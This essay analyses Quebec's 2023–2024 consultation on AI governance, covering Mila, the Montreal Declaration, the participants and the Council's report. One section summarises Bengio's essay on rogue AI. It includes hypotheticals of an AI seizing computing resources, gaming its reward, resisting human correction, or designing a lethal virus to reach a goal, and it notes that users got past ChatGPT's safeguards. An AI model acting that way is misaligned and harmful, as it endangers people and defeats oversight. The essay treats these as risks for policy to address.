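# Yoshua Bengio, Mila and Montreal researchers in Quebec's 2023–2024 consultation on AI governance

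## Montreal's AI institutes and the Montreal Declaration, 2017 to 2022

In April 2023 the government of Quebec asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Council), an advisory body, to lead a public consultation on how the province should govern artificial intelligence. The consultation ended in January 2024 with a report, *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), in which the Council recommended a general law on AI. Researchers from Quebec's AI institutes took part. This matters because some of them had already written the ethical principles that the Council presented as a model for the law, and because the province partly funded their institutes.

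Yoshua Bengio, the best known of these researchers, has taught computer science at the Université de Montréal since 1993. He helped pioneer deep learning, a method that trains artificial neural networks with several layers and has led to breakthroughs in speech recognition, computer vision and translation. In 2019 he shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

### Four institutes and their money

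Mila, the deep-learning institute, grew out of Bengio's laboratory. *Stratégie IA pour le Qc*, Bengio's (2019) slides for a talk to Quebec's legislators, dates the change from lab to Mila to 2014, while the Council's report gives 2017 as Mila's starting date. The first date is probably when the university lab was renamed, and the second when the present institute was founded. By mid-2019, Bengio counted more than 35 professors and more than 300 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers there.

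IVADO is a consortium for AI research, training and the transfer of results to people who can use them. In 2018, Bengio was scientific director of both IVADO and Mila. OBVIA, an observatory dating from the same year, studies the effects of AI and digital technology on society. It has its roots at Université Laval, in Quebec City, so it is not strictly a Montreal body. The last of the four, CEIMIA, is a Montreal centre founded largely to support the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), through which governments and experts run joint projects. In *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions* (2024), GPAI thanks CEIMIA's staff for their work behind the scenes.

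All four depend on public money. IVADO won a C$94 million federal grant in 2016, the largest the Université de Montréal had ever received, according to Bengio's slides. The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research-funding body, pays for OBVIA, while Mila and CEIMIA draw on both Quebec and Ottawa. Across the province, *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024) puts Quebec's spending on AI since 2017 at about C$800 million, on top of C$500 million from the federal government. The provincial sum covers research, training specialists and helping companies adopt AI, and is not broken down by institute.

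It does show why none of them came to the consultation as a disinterested adviser. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, the report's main authors, later argued that current funding let Quebec's AI researchers work on only a fraction of the problems they faced, and the Council recommended significant new investment in research, including AI safety. That may well be right, but it is also what one would expect government-funded institutes to want.

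### How the Declaration was made

The Université de Montréal started work on the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence in November 2017. In *The Montréal Declaration*, Bengio (2018) dates the first draft to a forum on 2 November, and the university opened the public process the next day. Experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI had proposed seven values as a starting point: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility.

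Two professors ran the project as scientific co-directors. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a political philosopher, led the drafting, and Christophe Abrassart, who teaches design and works on scenarios of the future, led the deliberations with citizens. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* lists Bengio as a member of the scientific team but does not credit him with a leading role in the drafting. Other members included Guillaume Chicoisne and Martin Gibert of IVADO, the legal scholar Catherine Régis, Lyse Langlois of Université Laval, and Joëlle Pineau, a McGill computer scientist who also directed Facebook's AI lab in Montreal.

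At each workshop, the organisers first explained what AI is and what ethical questions it raises. Participants then split into groups of five to eight, each with a facilitator, and discussed a story set in 2025 about education, health, justice, work or the "smart city". In one story, an AI assistant in a primary school identifies children with learning disabilities, and participants asked whether a child would keep that profile for the rest of their schooling. In another, a robot called Vigilo looks after an elderly woman with dementia, and her family can check everything it records. In a third, a refrigerator sends data on a couple's eating habits to their health insurer. Each group ended by proposing remedies; the group that discussed the refrigerator, for example, wanted Quebec to overhaul its Consumer Protection Act.

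Some people took part for a full day, and others attended a shorter "citizen café", answered an online questionnaire or sent in a brief, according to a summary of the workshops by Université de Montréal (2018). The events in the university's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* include evenings in public libraries, a discussion at Haïti House and a session for publishers, film directors and poets.

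The university reports 15 workshops over three months, with more than 500 participants. Dilhac told the federal ethics committee, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, that there were more than 20 events over eight months, some of them in Paris and Brussels, and that more than 500 people took part in person. The university's lower count probably leaves out the later events. Neither account separates ordinary citizens from experts and interested parties among the 500, which is a real gap for a text that claims democratic legitimacy.

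Dilhac defended the method before the committee, arguing that AI affects everyone, experts alone cannot settle conflicts between values in a diverse society, and people will not trust a technology if nobody consulted them about it. He added that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" in place of citizens and experts. The scientific team included Pineau, who directed Facebook's lab. Her membership is in some tension with his position, though she was also a university professor.

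The Declaration was signed on 4 December 2018 before an audience of about 500. In *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Mila endorsed it and invited all citizens to sign. Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, linked the Declaration to the province's plans in the launch release, *Principles and recommendations for ethical development of AI* (2018), predicting that the new observatory, OBVIA, announced the day before, would "most certainly" build on its principles.

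### Ten principles

The final text, Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), binds nobody. Its drafters hoped that companies would follow it and that legislators would turn it into law. It has ten principles, in no order of rank:

1. Well-being: AI must allow the well-being of all sentient beings to grow.
2. Respect for autonomy: AI should increase people's control over their lives and surroundings.
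3. Privacy and intimacy: people need protection from intrusion by AI and by systems that gather data.
4. Solidarity: AI must be compatible with the bonds between people and between generations.
5. Democratic participation: AI must be intelligible and justifiable, and open to public scrutiny and control.
6. Equity: AI must contribute to a just and equitable society.
7. Diversity and inclusion: AI must not narrow the range of opinions, cultures and ways of living.
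8. Prudence: everyone involved in developing AI must anticipate harm and act to avoid it.
9. Responsibility: AI must not lessen the responsibility of human beings for decisions.
10. Sustainable development: AI must be compatible with strong protection of the environment.

These headings contain 62 numbered clauses, which Dilhac rounded to 60 for the committee. Five of the seven original values remained as headings. Justice and knowledge were dropped, and solidarity, equity, diversity, sustainable development and prudence were added. Prudence, the principle closest to what people now call AI safety, therefore had no heading of its own in the experts' initial list.

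The Declaration's prudence principle has five clauses. The first calls for mechanisms to deal with "double use", the possibility that the same research or system can be used for both good and harm. The second recommends restricting public access to an algorithm when its misuse endangers public health or safety and is highly probable. The third requires AI systems, free or paid, to meet strict standards of reliability, security and integrity before they reach the market, and to undergo tests that endanger nobody and whose results are open to public authorities. The fourth covers the misuse of personal data. The last asks institutions and companies in dangerous sectors to share worldwide the errors and flaws they discover.

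The second clause sets two conditions and requires both. A misuse that could kill very many people but that most experts think unlikely would not meet the probability condition, so the clause would not support restricting access. Much of the later argument about advanced AI concerns this kind of risk, where the harm would be enormous and people disagree about how likely it is. The clause is also in tension with another in the section on democratic participation, under which AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". That section makes one exception to openness, which allows public authorities to withhold the code of decision-making algorithms that would pose a high risk of serious danger if misused.

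### What the text leaves out

None of the Declaration's 62 clauses deals with loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The nearest is a clause under democratic participation, which requires that people can verify "at all times" that AI systems are doing what their makers programmed them to do. It provides for inspection, on the assumption that whoever finds a fault can still act on it. Another clause reserves the decision to kill for human beings. It rules out handing that decision to a machine but does not address a machine making it without being given the authority.

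The Montreal Declaration says almost as little about extreme harm. One line of the introduction asks politicians to anticipate "the serious risks presented by AI development", but the risks listed in the preamble are restricted choices, lower living standards, disrupted labour markets, interference in politics, violated rights, inequality and environmental damage. The Declaration describes the illusion that calculation can master the future as the "first danger". The workshop stories that the university chose to publish also deal with subjects such as insurers and care robots rather than extreme harm.

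Bengio's own worries at the time were much the same. In his essay for the launch, he wrote that lethal autonomous weapons had concerned him from the start, partly because they could destabilise the world order. This was the closest he came to describing a catastrophic risk. He also worried about job losses and about discrimination by systems that learn from biased behaviour, such as police software that sends more officers to a neighbourhood, where they report more crime, which strengthens the bias in the data. He wanted a stronger social safety net, and he expected governments to have to force companies to use techniques that reduce discrimination. He therefore already wanted binding rules in 2018, but he did not express a fear that people might lose control of AI systems, at least in what he published about the Declaration.

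### Bengio's advice to Quebec in 2019

Six months later, on 5 June 2019, Bengio spoke at a scientific breakfast at the National Assembly, Quebec's legislature. The slides are the only evidence available here, so we can only guess what he emphasized when he spoke. The slides are mostly about economics, and the advice they list is clear enough.

Bengio first recommended that Quebec train AI specialists, keep them, and attract back those who had left, and that it extend training beyond the universities and beyond Montreal. He also advised the province to judge its strategy by the economic and social value it created and to care less about the number of jobs. Quebec should therefore favour companies with head offices in the province over branches of multinationals, whose profits other countries would tax. This advice ran against the usual boasts about Google and Microsoft opening labs in Montreal.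 He also wanted help for start-ups and small firms, with links to large companies and to government. The last item on the strategy slide presented ethics and the social sciences as a source of public trust.

In one slide, Bengio says that human-level AI is still far off and asks what is missing. Drawing on a distinction from psychology, he answered that machines had become good at fast, intuitive perception but still lacked slow, conscious reasoning, planning and an understanding of cause and effect. Another slide lists the areas where society needed norms: the job market, Big Brother-style surveillance, killer robots, bias, and monopolies that concentrate power. Loss of control is again missing, perhaps because human-level AI seemed too distant to be worth legislators' time. By March 2023, when Bengio signed a call for a pause of at least six months in developing advanced AI, his public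 position had changed a good deal.

### A claim of influence abroad

The Declaration's reputation in Quebec rests partly on its supposed influence elsewhere. According to Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, its principles strongly inspired two international recommendations. One is UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted. The other, endorsed by 46 countries, is the recommendation on AI of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The timing is consistent with this, since the OECD adopted its text in 2019 and UNESCO in 2021. But Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy make the claim without naming a drafter, a meeting or a borrowed clause.

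The principles in the Montreal Declaration can be roughly compared with those in the UNESCO and OECD lists. Fairness, responsibility and sustainability appear in all three. The UNESCO and OECD lists make transparency and explainability a separate principle, while the Declaration covers the idea in several clauses on democratic participation. Both also name safety in their headings, while the Declaration includes it under prudence. Solidarity may be the Declaration's most distinctive principle, and Dilhac told the federal committee that no other document of the kind contained it. Neither the UNESCO nor the OECD list has it as a heading, though the idea may appear there under another name.

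Words like fairness and responsibility are so common that their presence in both lists does not show how much one text influenced the other. Some influence is plausible, but the claim that it was strong rests on the Council's word, and the Council was arguing in the same report that Quebec led the world in responsible AI. Testimony from people who drafted either text and had no stake in Quebec's reputation would be much stronger evidence.

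The influence is easier to document inside Quebec. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Cahier de réflexion* (2023), a working paper for the consultation's committees, gives members two definitions of responsible AI. Under the first, written by Dilhac, AI development is responsible when it is compatible with protecting people's moral interests and fundamental rights, and the Declaration gives "a plausible interpretation" of these interests and rights. Under the second, from a 2022 publication by Mila and UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities, developers should build such values into every stage of a system's life. The Council kept the second definition in *Prêt pour l'IA*, where the sentence introducing it credits UN-Habitat but not Mila.

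## How the consultation began and who took part, March to November 2023

On 29 March 2023 Bengio and several hundred other researchers and technology figures signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and its signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk. In Mila's summary (2023), AI that can rival human intelligence may pose serious risks to society and humanity, and the labs should use the pause to develop protocols for making powerful systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Mila issued its release at 12:01 a.m. and invited journalists to an online question session at lunchtime. The release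 listed Bengio, not Mila, as a signatory, but Mila's press office clearly supported the letter.

### The meeting of 12 April and the mandate

Eight days later, Frédéric Beauchemin, a Liberal member of the National Assembly, asked the economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, a question that ChatGPT had written. Fitzgibbon replied that he would meet AI experts the following Wednesday to discuss an ethical framework, and he invited the opposition parties. CTV News' *ChatGPT asks Quebec economy minister a question in parliament* (2023) mentions the open letter as background but does not show that it prompted the meeting.

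In *Déclaration du porte-parole de l'opposition officielle en matière d'innovation*, Beauchemin (2023) thanked the minister for the invitation and Mila's staff for their welcome, so Fitzgibbon called the meeting and Mila hosted it. Mila (2023) described a roundtable on the same day, 12 April, at which Fitzgibbon and other provincial representatives talked with Bengio, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano and others about recent advances and the need to govern AI better. The government later described a "non-partisan" meeting on 12 April between AI experts and elected members of several parties. The date, the minister and the host all match, so this was almost certainly the same event, and Bengio was almost certainly there.

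That morning Fitzgibbon, accompanied by the minister for digital affairs, Éric Caire, announced C$21 million over three years for Mila, according to *Intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), from the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie. The grant was part of a 2022–2027 research strategy, so it was probably in preparation well before the open letter. Still, on the same day, the government was funding Mila and asking its leaders how to regulate their field. Beauchemin, who complained on other grounds, wanted a national public discussion and asked the government to let Quebecers "see, hear and understand" what the technology involved.

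On 27 April Fitzgibbon gave the Council a mandate to coordinate groups of experts, hold public forums and, if possible, submit recommendations that autumn. The announcement, *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), from the Cabinet du ministre de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de l'Énergie, presents the mandate as a result of the 12 April meeting and mentions neither the open letter nor a pause. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy's January 2024 summary opens with the call for a pause, names Bengio, and then moves to the government's concerns and the mandate. The letter may well have made the meeting more urgent, but at the time the government gave only the meeting as the reason for the mandate.

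### Experts, a questionnaire and a forum

The Council and the economy ministry settled on six themes:

1. the governance of AI
2. public investment in research and in companies
3. the state's own use of AI
4. work and employment
5. other effects on society, narrowed to democracy, the environment, and arts and culture
6. Quebec's role in international governance

The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) named ten co-leads when it launched the consultation on 4 May, and the number later grew to 15. It also said that Forum IA Québec, which brought together the main players in the province's AI sector, had become part of the Council on 31 January. The Council therefore had close ties to the sector three months before the government asked it to consider how to regulate AI.

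The co-leads first met on 12 May. The Council and the co-leads held 14 workshops between 9 June and 2 October, as well as focus groups and interviews, according to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024). They chose the experts themselves, for their technical or social knowledge of AI. The Council counted nearly 250 experts in total. Its lists contain about 160 respondents, 15 co-leads and some 45 officials, several of them federal, so the total seems to include many civil servants.

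Anyone not invited to the workshops could answer an online questionnaire between 8 June and 14 July. The Council opened it because workshop places were limited. The page drew more than 6,300 visits and 422 complete, valid contributions from individuals and organisations. Because respondents chose to take part, their answers cannot be taken to represent public opinion, but the questionnaire let them comment before the Council had drafted its proposals.

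The forum took place on 2 November, after drafting had started. Nearly 1,500 people registered and about 250 came to the Centre Mont-Royal in Montreal, according to the Council's activity report. Elsewhere in the report, the Council writes that more than 1,500 people took part in the exchanges, apparently counting everyone who registered. The day began with a fable written by ChatGPT, in which a fox argues for leaving AI alone and an owl asks what will happen when AI surpasses humans. Speakers then presented preliminary findings on the themes and took questions, and people could also post comments on a digital wall.

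### The researchers' places

All four institutes had a co-lead. The table shows where the main researchers and institute heads took part.

| Person | Affiliation | Part in the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Valérie Pisano | Mila | Co-lead, international role |
| Catherine Régis | Université de Montréal, GPAI | Co-lead, international role |
| Luc Vinet | IVADO | Co-lead, investment |
| Lyse Langlois | OBVIA | Co-lead, effects on society |
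| Sophie Fallaha | CEIMIA | Co-lead, effects on society |
| Jocelyn Maclure | McGill, Quebec's science ethics commission | Co-lead, effects on society |
| Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin | Polytechnique Montréal, CIRANO | Co-lead, work |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | Mila | Respondent, international role |
| Doina Precup | McGill, Google | Respondent, investment |
| Hugo Larochelle | Université de Montréal, Google | Respondent, investment |
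| Guillaume Chicoisne | IVADO | Respondent, investment |
| Marc-Antoine Dilhac | Université de Montréal | Respondent, work |
| Christophe Abrassart | Université de Montréal | Respondent, effects on society |
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila | On neither list; on the forum programme |

Dilhac and Abrassart, who had led the development of the Montreal Declaration, were not among the respondents on governance, the theme under which the Council considered a law. Precup and Larochelle each held a university post and led a Google research team in Montreal, so the investment groups also heard from them as industry researchers.

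Bengio's absence from the lists is odd, because Fitzgibbon had cited him to defend the process. In early June the government refused a Liberal request for a parliamentary commission on ChatGPT. Haroun Bouazzi, of the left-wing party Québec solidaire, called the refusal irresponsible and warned about lost jobs and risks to democracy. Fitzgibbon answered that the government was already consulting experts, including Bengio, and would publish the results, according to CTV News' *There will be no parliamentary commission on ChatGPT in Quebec* (2023). The story dates from 7 June, two days before the first expert workshop, so Fitzgibbon may have been thinking of the April roundtable or private conversations.

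The Council planned only one direct role for Bengio, at the forum. The programme in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Cahier de participation* (2023) lists him as speaking by video in the opening session on governing the risks of AI and making it safe. He and Régis were due at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England that day, according to India Education Diary's *Researchers Uncover Promising Advancements in Enhancing AI Safety* (2023), apparently a reposted university announcement. The session began at nine in the morning in Montreal, early afternoon in England, so he could have joined from the summit. The Council's later account of the forum mentions words of welcome and the thematic presentations but not Bengio. He probably spoke, but the programme shows only that he was scheduled to.

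The summit may also explain why the international-role group had no slot at the forum, though Pisano could presumably have presented its work without Régis.

Bengio had a more formal role at the federal level. A photograph in Hemmadi's (2023) *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law* shows him at a Montreal meeting of the federal innovation minister's AI advisory council in April 2023. Pisano and Prud'homme could have passed on his views in the Quebec consultation, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

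### Who wrote the recommendations

The co-leads influenced what the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Council) heard by helping to define each theme, choose the experts and run the workshops. They then met the Council in late September, on 18 October and on 27 November to work on the recommendations. The Council lists only itself and the co-leads as participants in these sessions, so the respondents did not take part.

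Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte, the Council's director for the adoption of innovation and AI, was in charge of the whole process. She and Réjean Roy, its strategic adviser on AI, wrote the final report, and both also belonged to the Council's team in the investment and international-role groups. The Council says it based its synthesis on recommendations "determined together with" the co-leads, which suggests that they agreed on the substance and that Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy decided how to word and arrange it. But the Council reports no votes or dissents and does not explain what happened when a co-lead disagreed. It most likely made the final decisions, since it submitted the report in its own name.

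Co-leads who wanted to go further could write their own report. Those responsible for effects on society did so, and the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024) published their report, which includes a discussion of the use of AI to distort public debate. For the other groups, the best evidence is usually the workshop notes, which the consulting firm Aviseo helped to write. In the notes on investment and international affairs, proposals are attributed only to "respondents" or "a participant", so none can be credited to Precup, Larochelle or Prud'homme individually.

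### Quebec's international role

Pisano and Régis held their workshop at Mila on 12 June. They asked how Quebec could become an international leader in responsible AI, and the answers were mostly about reputation and access. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le rôle du Québec dans l'encadrement international de l'IA*, participants thought that Quebec's standing depended too much on a few people, organisations and achievements, such as Bengio, Mila and the Montreal Declaration, and that the Declaration's benefits were fading as other countries and organisations produced their own rules. The Conseil later took a more favourable view of the Declaration's influence abroad.

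The group wanted Quebec to pick a small number of international bodies and pay for its experts to take part. Most Quebec companies could not afford to work on technical standards at the International Organization for Standardization, for example. Participants admitted that nobody fully knew which Quebecers were active abroad or what they were doing, so they proposed a map of these people and a unit in the international relations ministry to look for openings. They also wanted help for companies that did not know how to apply the OECD's principles in their daily work, and more training for experts from abroad, especially from the global South.

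The most ambitious proposals were for new institutions. Participants suggested reviving the original plan for GPAI, which was to create an international body to arbitrate disputes over AI, and basing that body in Montreal. They also proposed a shared international computing centre. The group openly acknowledged that these ideas would serve Quebec's interests as well as the world's.

### Investment in research and business

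Vinet shared the investment theme with Rémi Quirion, the chief scientist, and Julien Billot of Scale AI, a federally backed organisation that promotes AI in industry. They worked with one group on research and another on companies.

The research group noted that nobody had precisely defined "responsible" AI, which made it hard to fund. Its proposals, in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre des investissements en recherche et dans le secteur privé*, include:

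- grants lasting three to seven years for work across disciplines, with more tolerance of failure
- a better balance between basic and applied research
- ethical, legal, social, economic and environmental criteria in applications for funding
- audits of AI systems, which researchers would help to design
- more support for the humanities and social sciences, which one participant put at 1% of public investment in AI

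Participants thought longer funding programmes mattered more than larger ones. But they singled out the social sciences as short of funds, and one mentioned that some key OBVIA researchers received a grant of only C$5,600 a year.

Participants disagreed about open research. Mila publishes the code of its algorithms, and some wondered whether this was the best way for Quebec to profit from research it had paid for. An additional recommendation, prepared largely with intellectual-property specialists, went further and called for a provincial strategy on when to publish, patent or sell AI technology, and for "strategic control" over technology in critical fields. The reasoning was that foreign companies would otherwise profit from Quebec's public research and leave the province dependent on tools poorly suited to its language and culture. The recommendation is in some tension with the Declaration's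 call for open research.

The business group had more executives, from companies such as Bombardier, CAE and Thales. It agreed to aim for higher productivity, greater competitiveness abroad and projects with social value, but disagreed on whether to favour strategic industries or support AI across the whole economy. Participants wanted simpler help for small firms, many of which did not yet manage their data well enough to use AI. They accepted rules as long as these were flexible and close to those of Quebec's main partners, because they feared companies would otherwise leave. They also suggested a neutral outside body to assess the effects of AI systems, and criteria that could rule out investment in fields such as weapons.

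Both groups also complained that public discussion of AI was too negative, and the research group proposed training journalists to give a more balanced picture. The suggestion came from people who develop or fund AI, less than three months after the open letter, and it was self-interested even if some of the coverage was poor.

### Criticism of the choice of participants

The opposition argued in June that elected members should question experts in public. The government replied that it was already consulting experts, which did not really address the objection. A later article from the IRPP, a Canadian policy institute, welcomed the Council's initiative but referred to "what has been described as a public forum". This scepticism was fair, because the minister's office had promised in April to hold forums where civil society could contribute, yet the Council told attendees at the November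 event that it was "not a public consultation" but a place to meet and exchange ideas.

In October, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) had described the forum's purpose as validating and enriching its proposed directions. The head of Quebec's privacy commission, which took part in the governance group, similarly told federal legislators that the forum was meant to test preliminary findings and gather reactions (openparliament.ca). The Conseil met the co-leads once more after the forum, so the public's comments could still have changed the recommendations.

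The Council argued for the process before the IRPP article appeared. It had deliberately chosen co-leads from both the AI sector and civil society, and had used the questionnaire to reach people outside the workshops. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also wrote that the issues were too important to leave to AI experts or politicians alone.

The lists partly support this. Six of the 15 co-leads came from AI organisations, but the others included Éric Gingras, president of a union federation, and the president of the order of engineers. Several unions also responded on work, and the group on effects on society heard from artists' and cultural organisations. The research-investment group, which decided what to recommend on research funding, was much narrower. Its 18 outside participants were largely people who distributed or received that funding. Almost all came from universities, research centres,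 technology-transfer bodies and the province's research fund, and none represented a union or a citizens' group.

Some participants also took a public position before the work was over. Anne-Sophie Hulin, a law professor at the Université de Sherbrooke, co-led the governance theme, and Céline Castets-Renard of the University of Ottawa was a respondent on three themes. On 27 September, five days before the governance group's second workshop, they published an article whose title translates as "The time for a law on artificial intelligence has come", listed in IRPP's *Intelligence artificielle*.

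## How warnings of catastrophic risk entered the January 2024 report

On 22 May 2023, ten days after the co-leads first met, Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay about how people could lose control of AI. The Council cited the French version in *Prêt pour l'IA*, where it made an exception to its rule that Quebec should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology.

Régis, a co-lead of the consultation, and Dilhac, a respondent on work, knew Bengio's argument early because they commented on a draft of his essay. Bengio thanked them for their comments, but this does not show that either agreed with him or raised the subject in a workshop. OBVIA also lists the essay in its online library.

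### The argument of the essay

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The definition covers any system that could do this, even one that never does. He also defines an autonomous, goal-directed entity as one that sets goals for itself and tries to achieve them. These may be steps towards something a person asked for, so a machine can be autonomous in this sense while carrying out orders. He then offers two hypotheses and three claims:

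- **Hypothesis 1:** human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because the brain is itself a biological machine.
- **Hypothesis 2:** a computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because digital hardware has further advantages.
- **Claim 1:** if both hypotheses are true, someone could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals autonomously.
- **Claim 2:** such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
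- **Claim 3:** someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as people knew the principles behind superintelligence.

According to Bengio, scientists generally accept the first hypothesis. Rejecting it would mean believing that intelligence needs a supernatural ingredient, or that computation on other hardware could never reproduce what the brain does. He supports the second by pointing out that copies of one system can run on many computers and pool what each has learned, and that a computer can take in far more text than any person could read. Computers can also use far more power. A brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 chips for training language models draws about a million watts. He concedes that evolution has given brains some learning tricks that AI still lacks.

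To support claim 1, Bengio then only has to show that such a machine can be given goals. Engineers can already do this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. To illustrate claim 2, he imagines people asking an AI to fix climate change without defining harm clearly enough. The AI might design a virus that kills much of the population, because humans are the main obstacle to the goal.

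Bengio admits that claim 2 more or less follows from his definitions, and claim 3 concerns only what someone could build. Neither claim includes a date or a probability. The argument so far is hard to fault but does not establish much. The case for alarm depends on how a rogue AI might come about, and Bengio describes several ways.

The simplest way for a rogue AI to arise is that somebody builds one on purpose. A nuclear weapon takes huge amounts of capital and expertise and destroys one city or region, whereas a recipe for a rogue AI could spread freely, and a few people who wanted to kill on a large scale would be enough. Bengio was not reassured by the safeguards of the time, because users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release, and anyone could write their own instructions for an open-source model.

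An AI could also go rogue by accident. It might adopt a harmful subgoal, such as taking over most of the planet's computing capacity, because this would help with its task. Or it might find a way to obtain its reward without doing the task. Researchers call this "wireheading", after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain until it dies of hunger or thirst. Such an AI might do anything to keep the reward coming, including resisting people who tried to correct it. Bengio compares it to a corporation that society tells to maximise profit within the law and that then lobbies to change the law.

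Competition could make all this more likely. Companies and armies will choose the systems that perform best, and if these tend to be more autonomous, AI will become more autonomous even if nobody intends it.

Bengio's first remedy was a ban on giving autonomy to powerful systems, for example those more capable than GPT-4. He also wanted international treaties, slower research in the riskiest directions, and more work on AI that helps people understand the world but does not act in it. The rest of his programme was much broader, including less inequality, mental health care for everyone and an end to war, so that fewer people would want to cause mass destruction. A province could do little about most of that, but it could regulate powerful systems within its territory and fund research.

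### Two objections

Bengio raises the objection that a rogue AI may never appear, since researchers may learn to align AI reliably, so that its actions match what people intend. He accepts that this is possible, but replies that nobody had managed it and that even a slight misalignment could do great damage if the machine were much more powerful than the people around it. He also asks how anyone would ensure that every developer followed the safe method once it existed.

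This is a reasonable case for caution, but it leaves a harder objection largely unanswered. By the time someone could build a rogue superintelligence, governments and companies would presumably have very capable AI too, and could use it to find and stop the attacker. Bengio therefore needs to show that a rogue AI would be catastrophic for a society with AI defences, and most of his examples assume a society closer to that of 2023. A month later, his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) did include safe AI systems among the possible means of protection. How well they would work depends on whether attack is easier than defence. It may well be easier with engineered viruses, because a virus can spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine.

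In the FAQ, Bengio wrote that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry. He thought superhuman abilities might be a few years away, or decades.

### From the essay to the October statement

At the end of May, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, were the lead signatories of a short statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading labs also signed, according to the newsletter Obsolete. A longer paper followed in October, with Bengio and Hinton as first authors and Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman among the co-authors. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" and argued that nobody knew how to align AI reliably with complex values.

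The October paper came out while the Council was drafting its report. In the opening chapter, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy cite it to show that experts' concern was growing. In March, many had asked for a pause, and now a new group, again including Bengio, wanted governments to adopt robust rules quickly. They cite the paper again in the chapter on research, next to a June news story about Bengio's decision to work on safer uses of AI.

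The opening chapter treats the worries of experts and of the public separately. The Council writes that members of the public are concerned about not knowing whether they are talking to a machine, unexplained decisions, discrimination, personal data, fake videos, cyberattacks, military uses, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. It does not list loss of control among these concerns, but says experts warn about "uncontrolled development" in a race between technology giants. The Council does not tie its list to responses to the online questionnaire, so the list is weak evidence of what Quebecers thought, but it shows that the Council regarded catastrophic risk mainly as a concern of specialists.

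### An exception for foundation models

The Council wanted the future law to classify AI by use, as the federal and European bills did, and it sketched four levels of risk:

| Level of risk | The Council's examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Surveillance of a population, manipulation of children, scoring citizens on their behaviour | Ban |
| High | Biometric identification in aviation or health, management of infrastructure | Binding rules |
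| Limited | A chatbot that talks to customers | Minimum standards of transparency |
| Minimal or none | Restaurant bookings, sorting products from an assembly line | No particular control |

This scale works for a product with a known purpose but badly for a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to tasks as different as booking a restaurant table and helping to run a power grid. It would also do little about the dangers in Bengio's essay, which come from a system's capabilities and goals. People could lose control of such a system before anyone had put it to a use that the law classed as high-risk.

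Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy discuss this in a box on generative AI and high-capability systems, which they call "an exception". They write that some systems might need special attention because of their power, namely foundation models and any later system that might count as "general AI". These systems are hard to classify by use because they have no particular use, so specific rules might be prudent "to avoid a loss of control". The note to that sentence cites Bengio's essay and a 2022 paper on foundation models by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues.

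The Montreal Declaration did not address loss of control, so the box goes well beyond the text the Council wanted to use as a model. Given the citation, Bengio's essay very likely contributed to this. It was probably not the only influence, because other governments were also starting to treat these systems separately. In September 2023, for example, Ottawa published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which the Council recommended as a possible source of principles.

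The proposal is thin. It does not explain how powerful a model would have to be for the rules to apply, what tests it would have to pass or who could stop its release. The main text makes the exception without qualification, but the box says only that rules "might" be needed. The examples given are GPT-3, LLaMA and DALL-E, although the March letter and Bengio's essay were about systems beyond GPT-4. These may simply have been chosen as familiar names. None of the report's 12 priority recommendations mentions foundation models or loss of control.

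The Council left a way to go further. It wanted an independent authority to write regulations, partly so that it could quickly revise the classification of AI systems as they became more capable. The regulator could have used this power to set strict rules for the strongest models if it shared Bengio's concerns, but it could also have left the classification unchanged.

### Midas, a coffee robot and money for research

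The chapter on research discusses alignment. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy begin with more ordinary safety problems, such as how a self-driving car should react to a deer or sudden fog. They note that staff at Cruise, a robotaxi company in California, had to step in remotely every four to eight kilometres on average. They then call for research to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons or commit fraud, and to ensure that systems act on their designers' true intentions or preferences.

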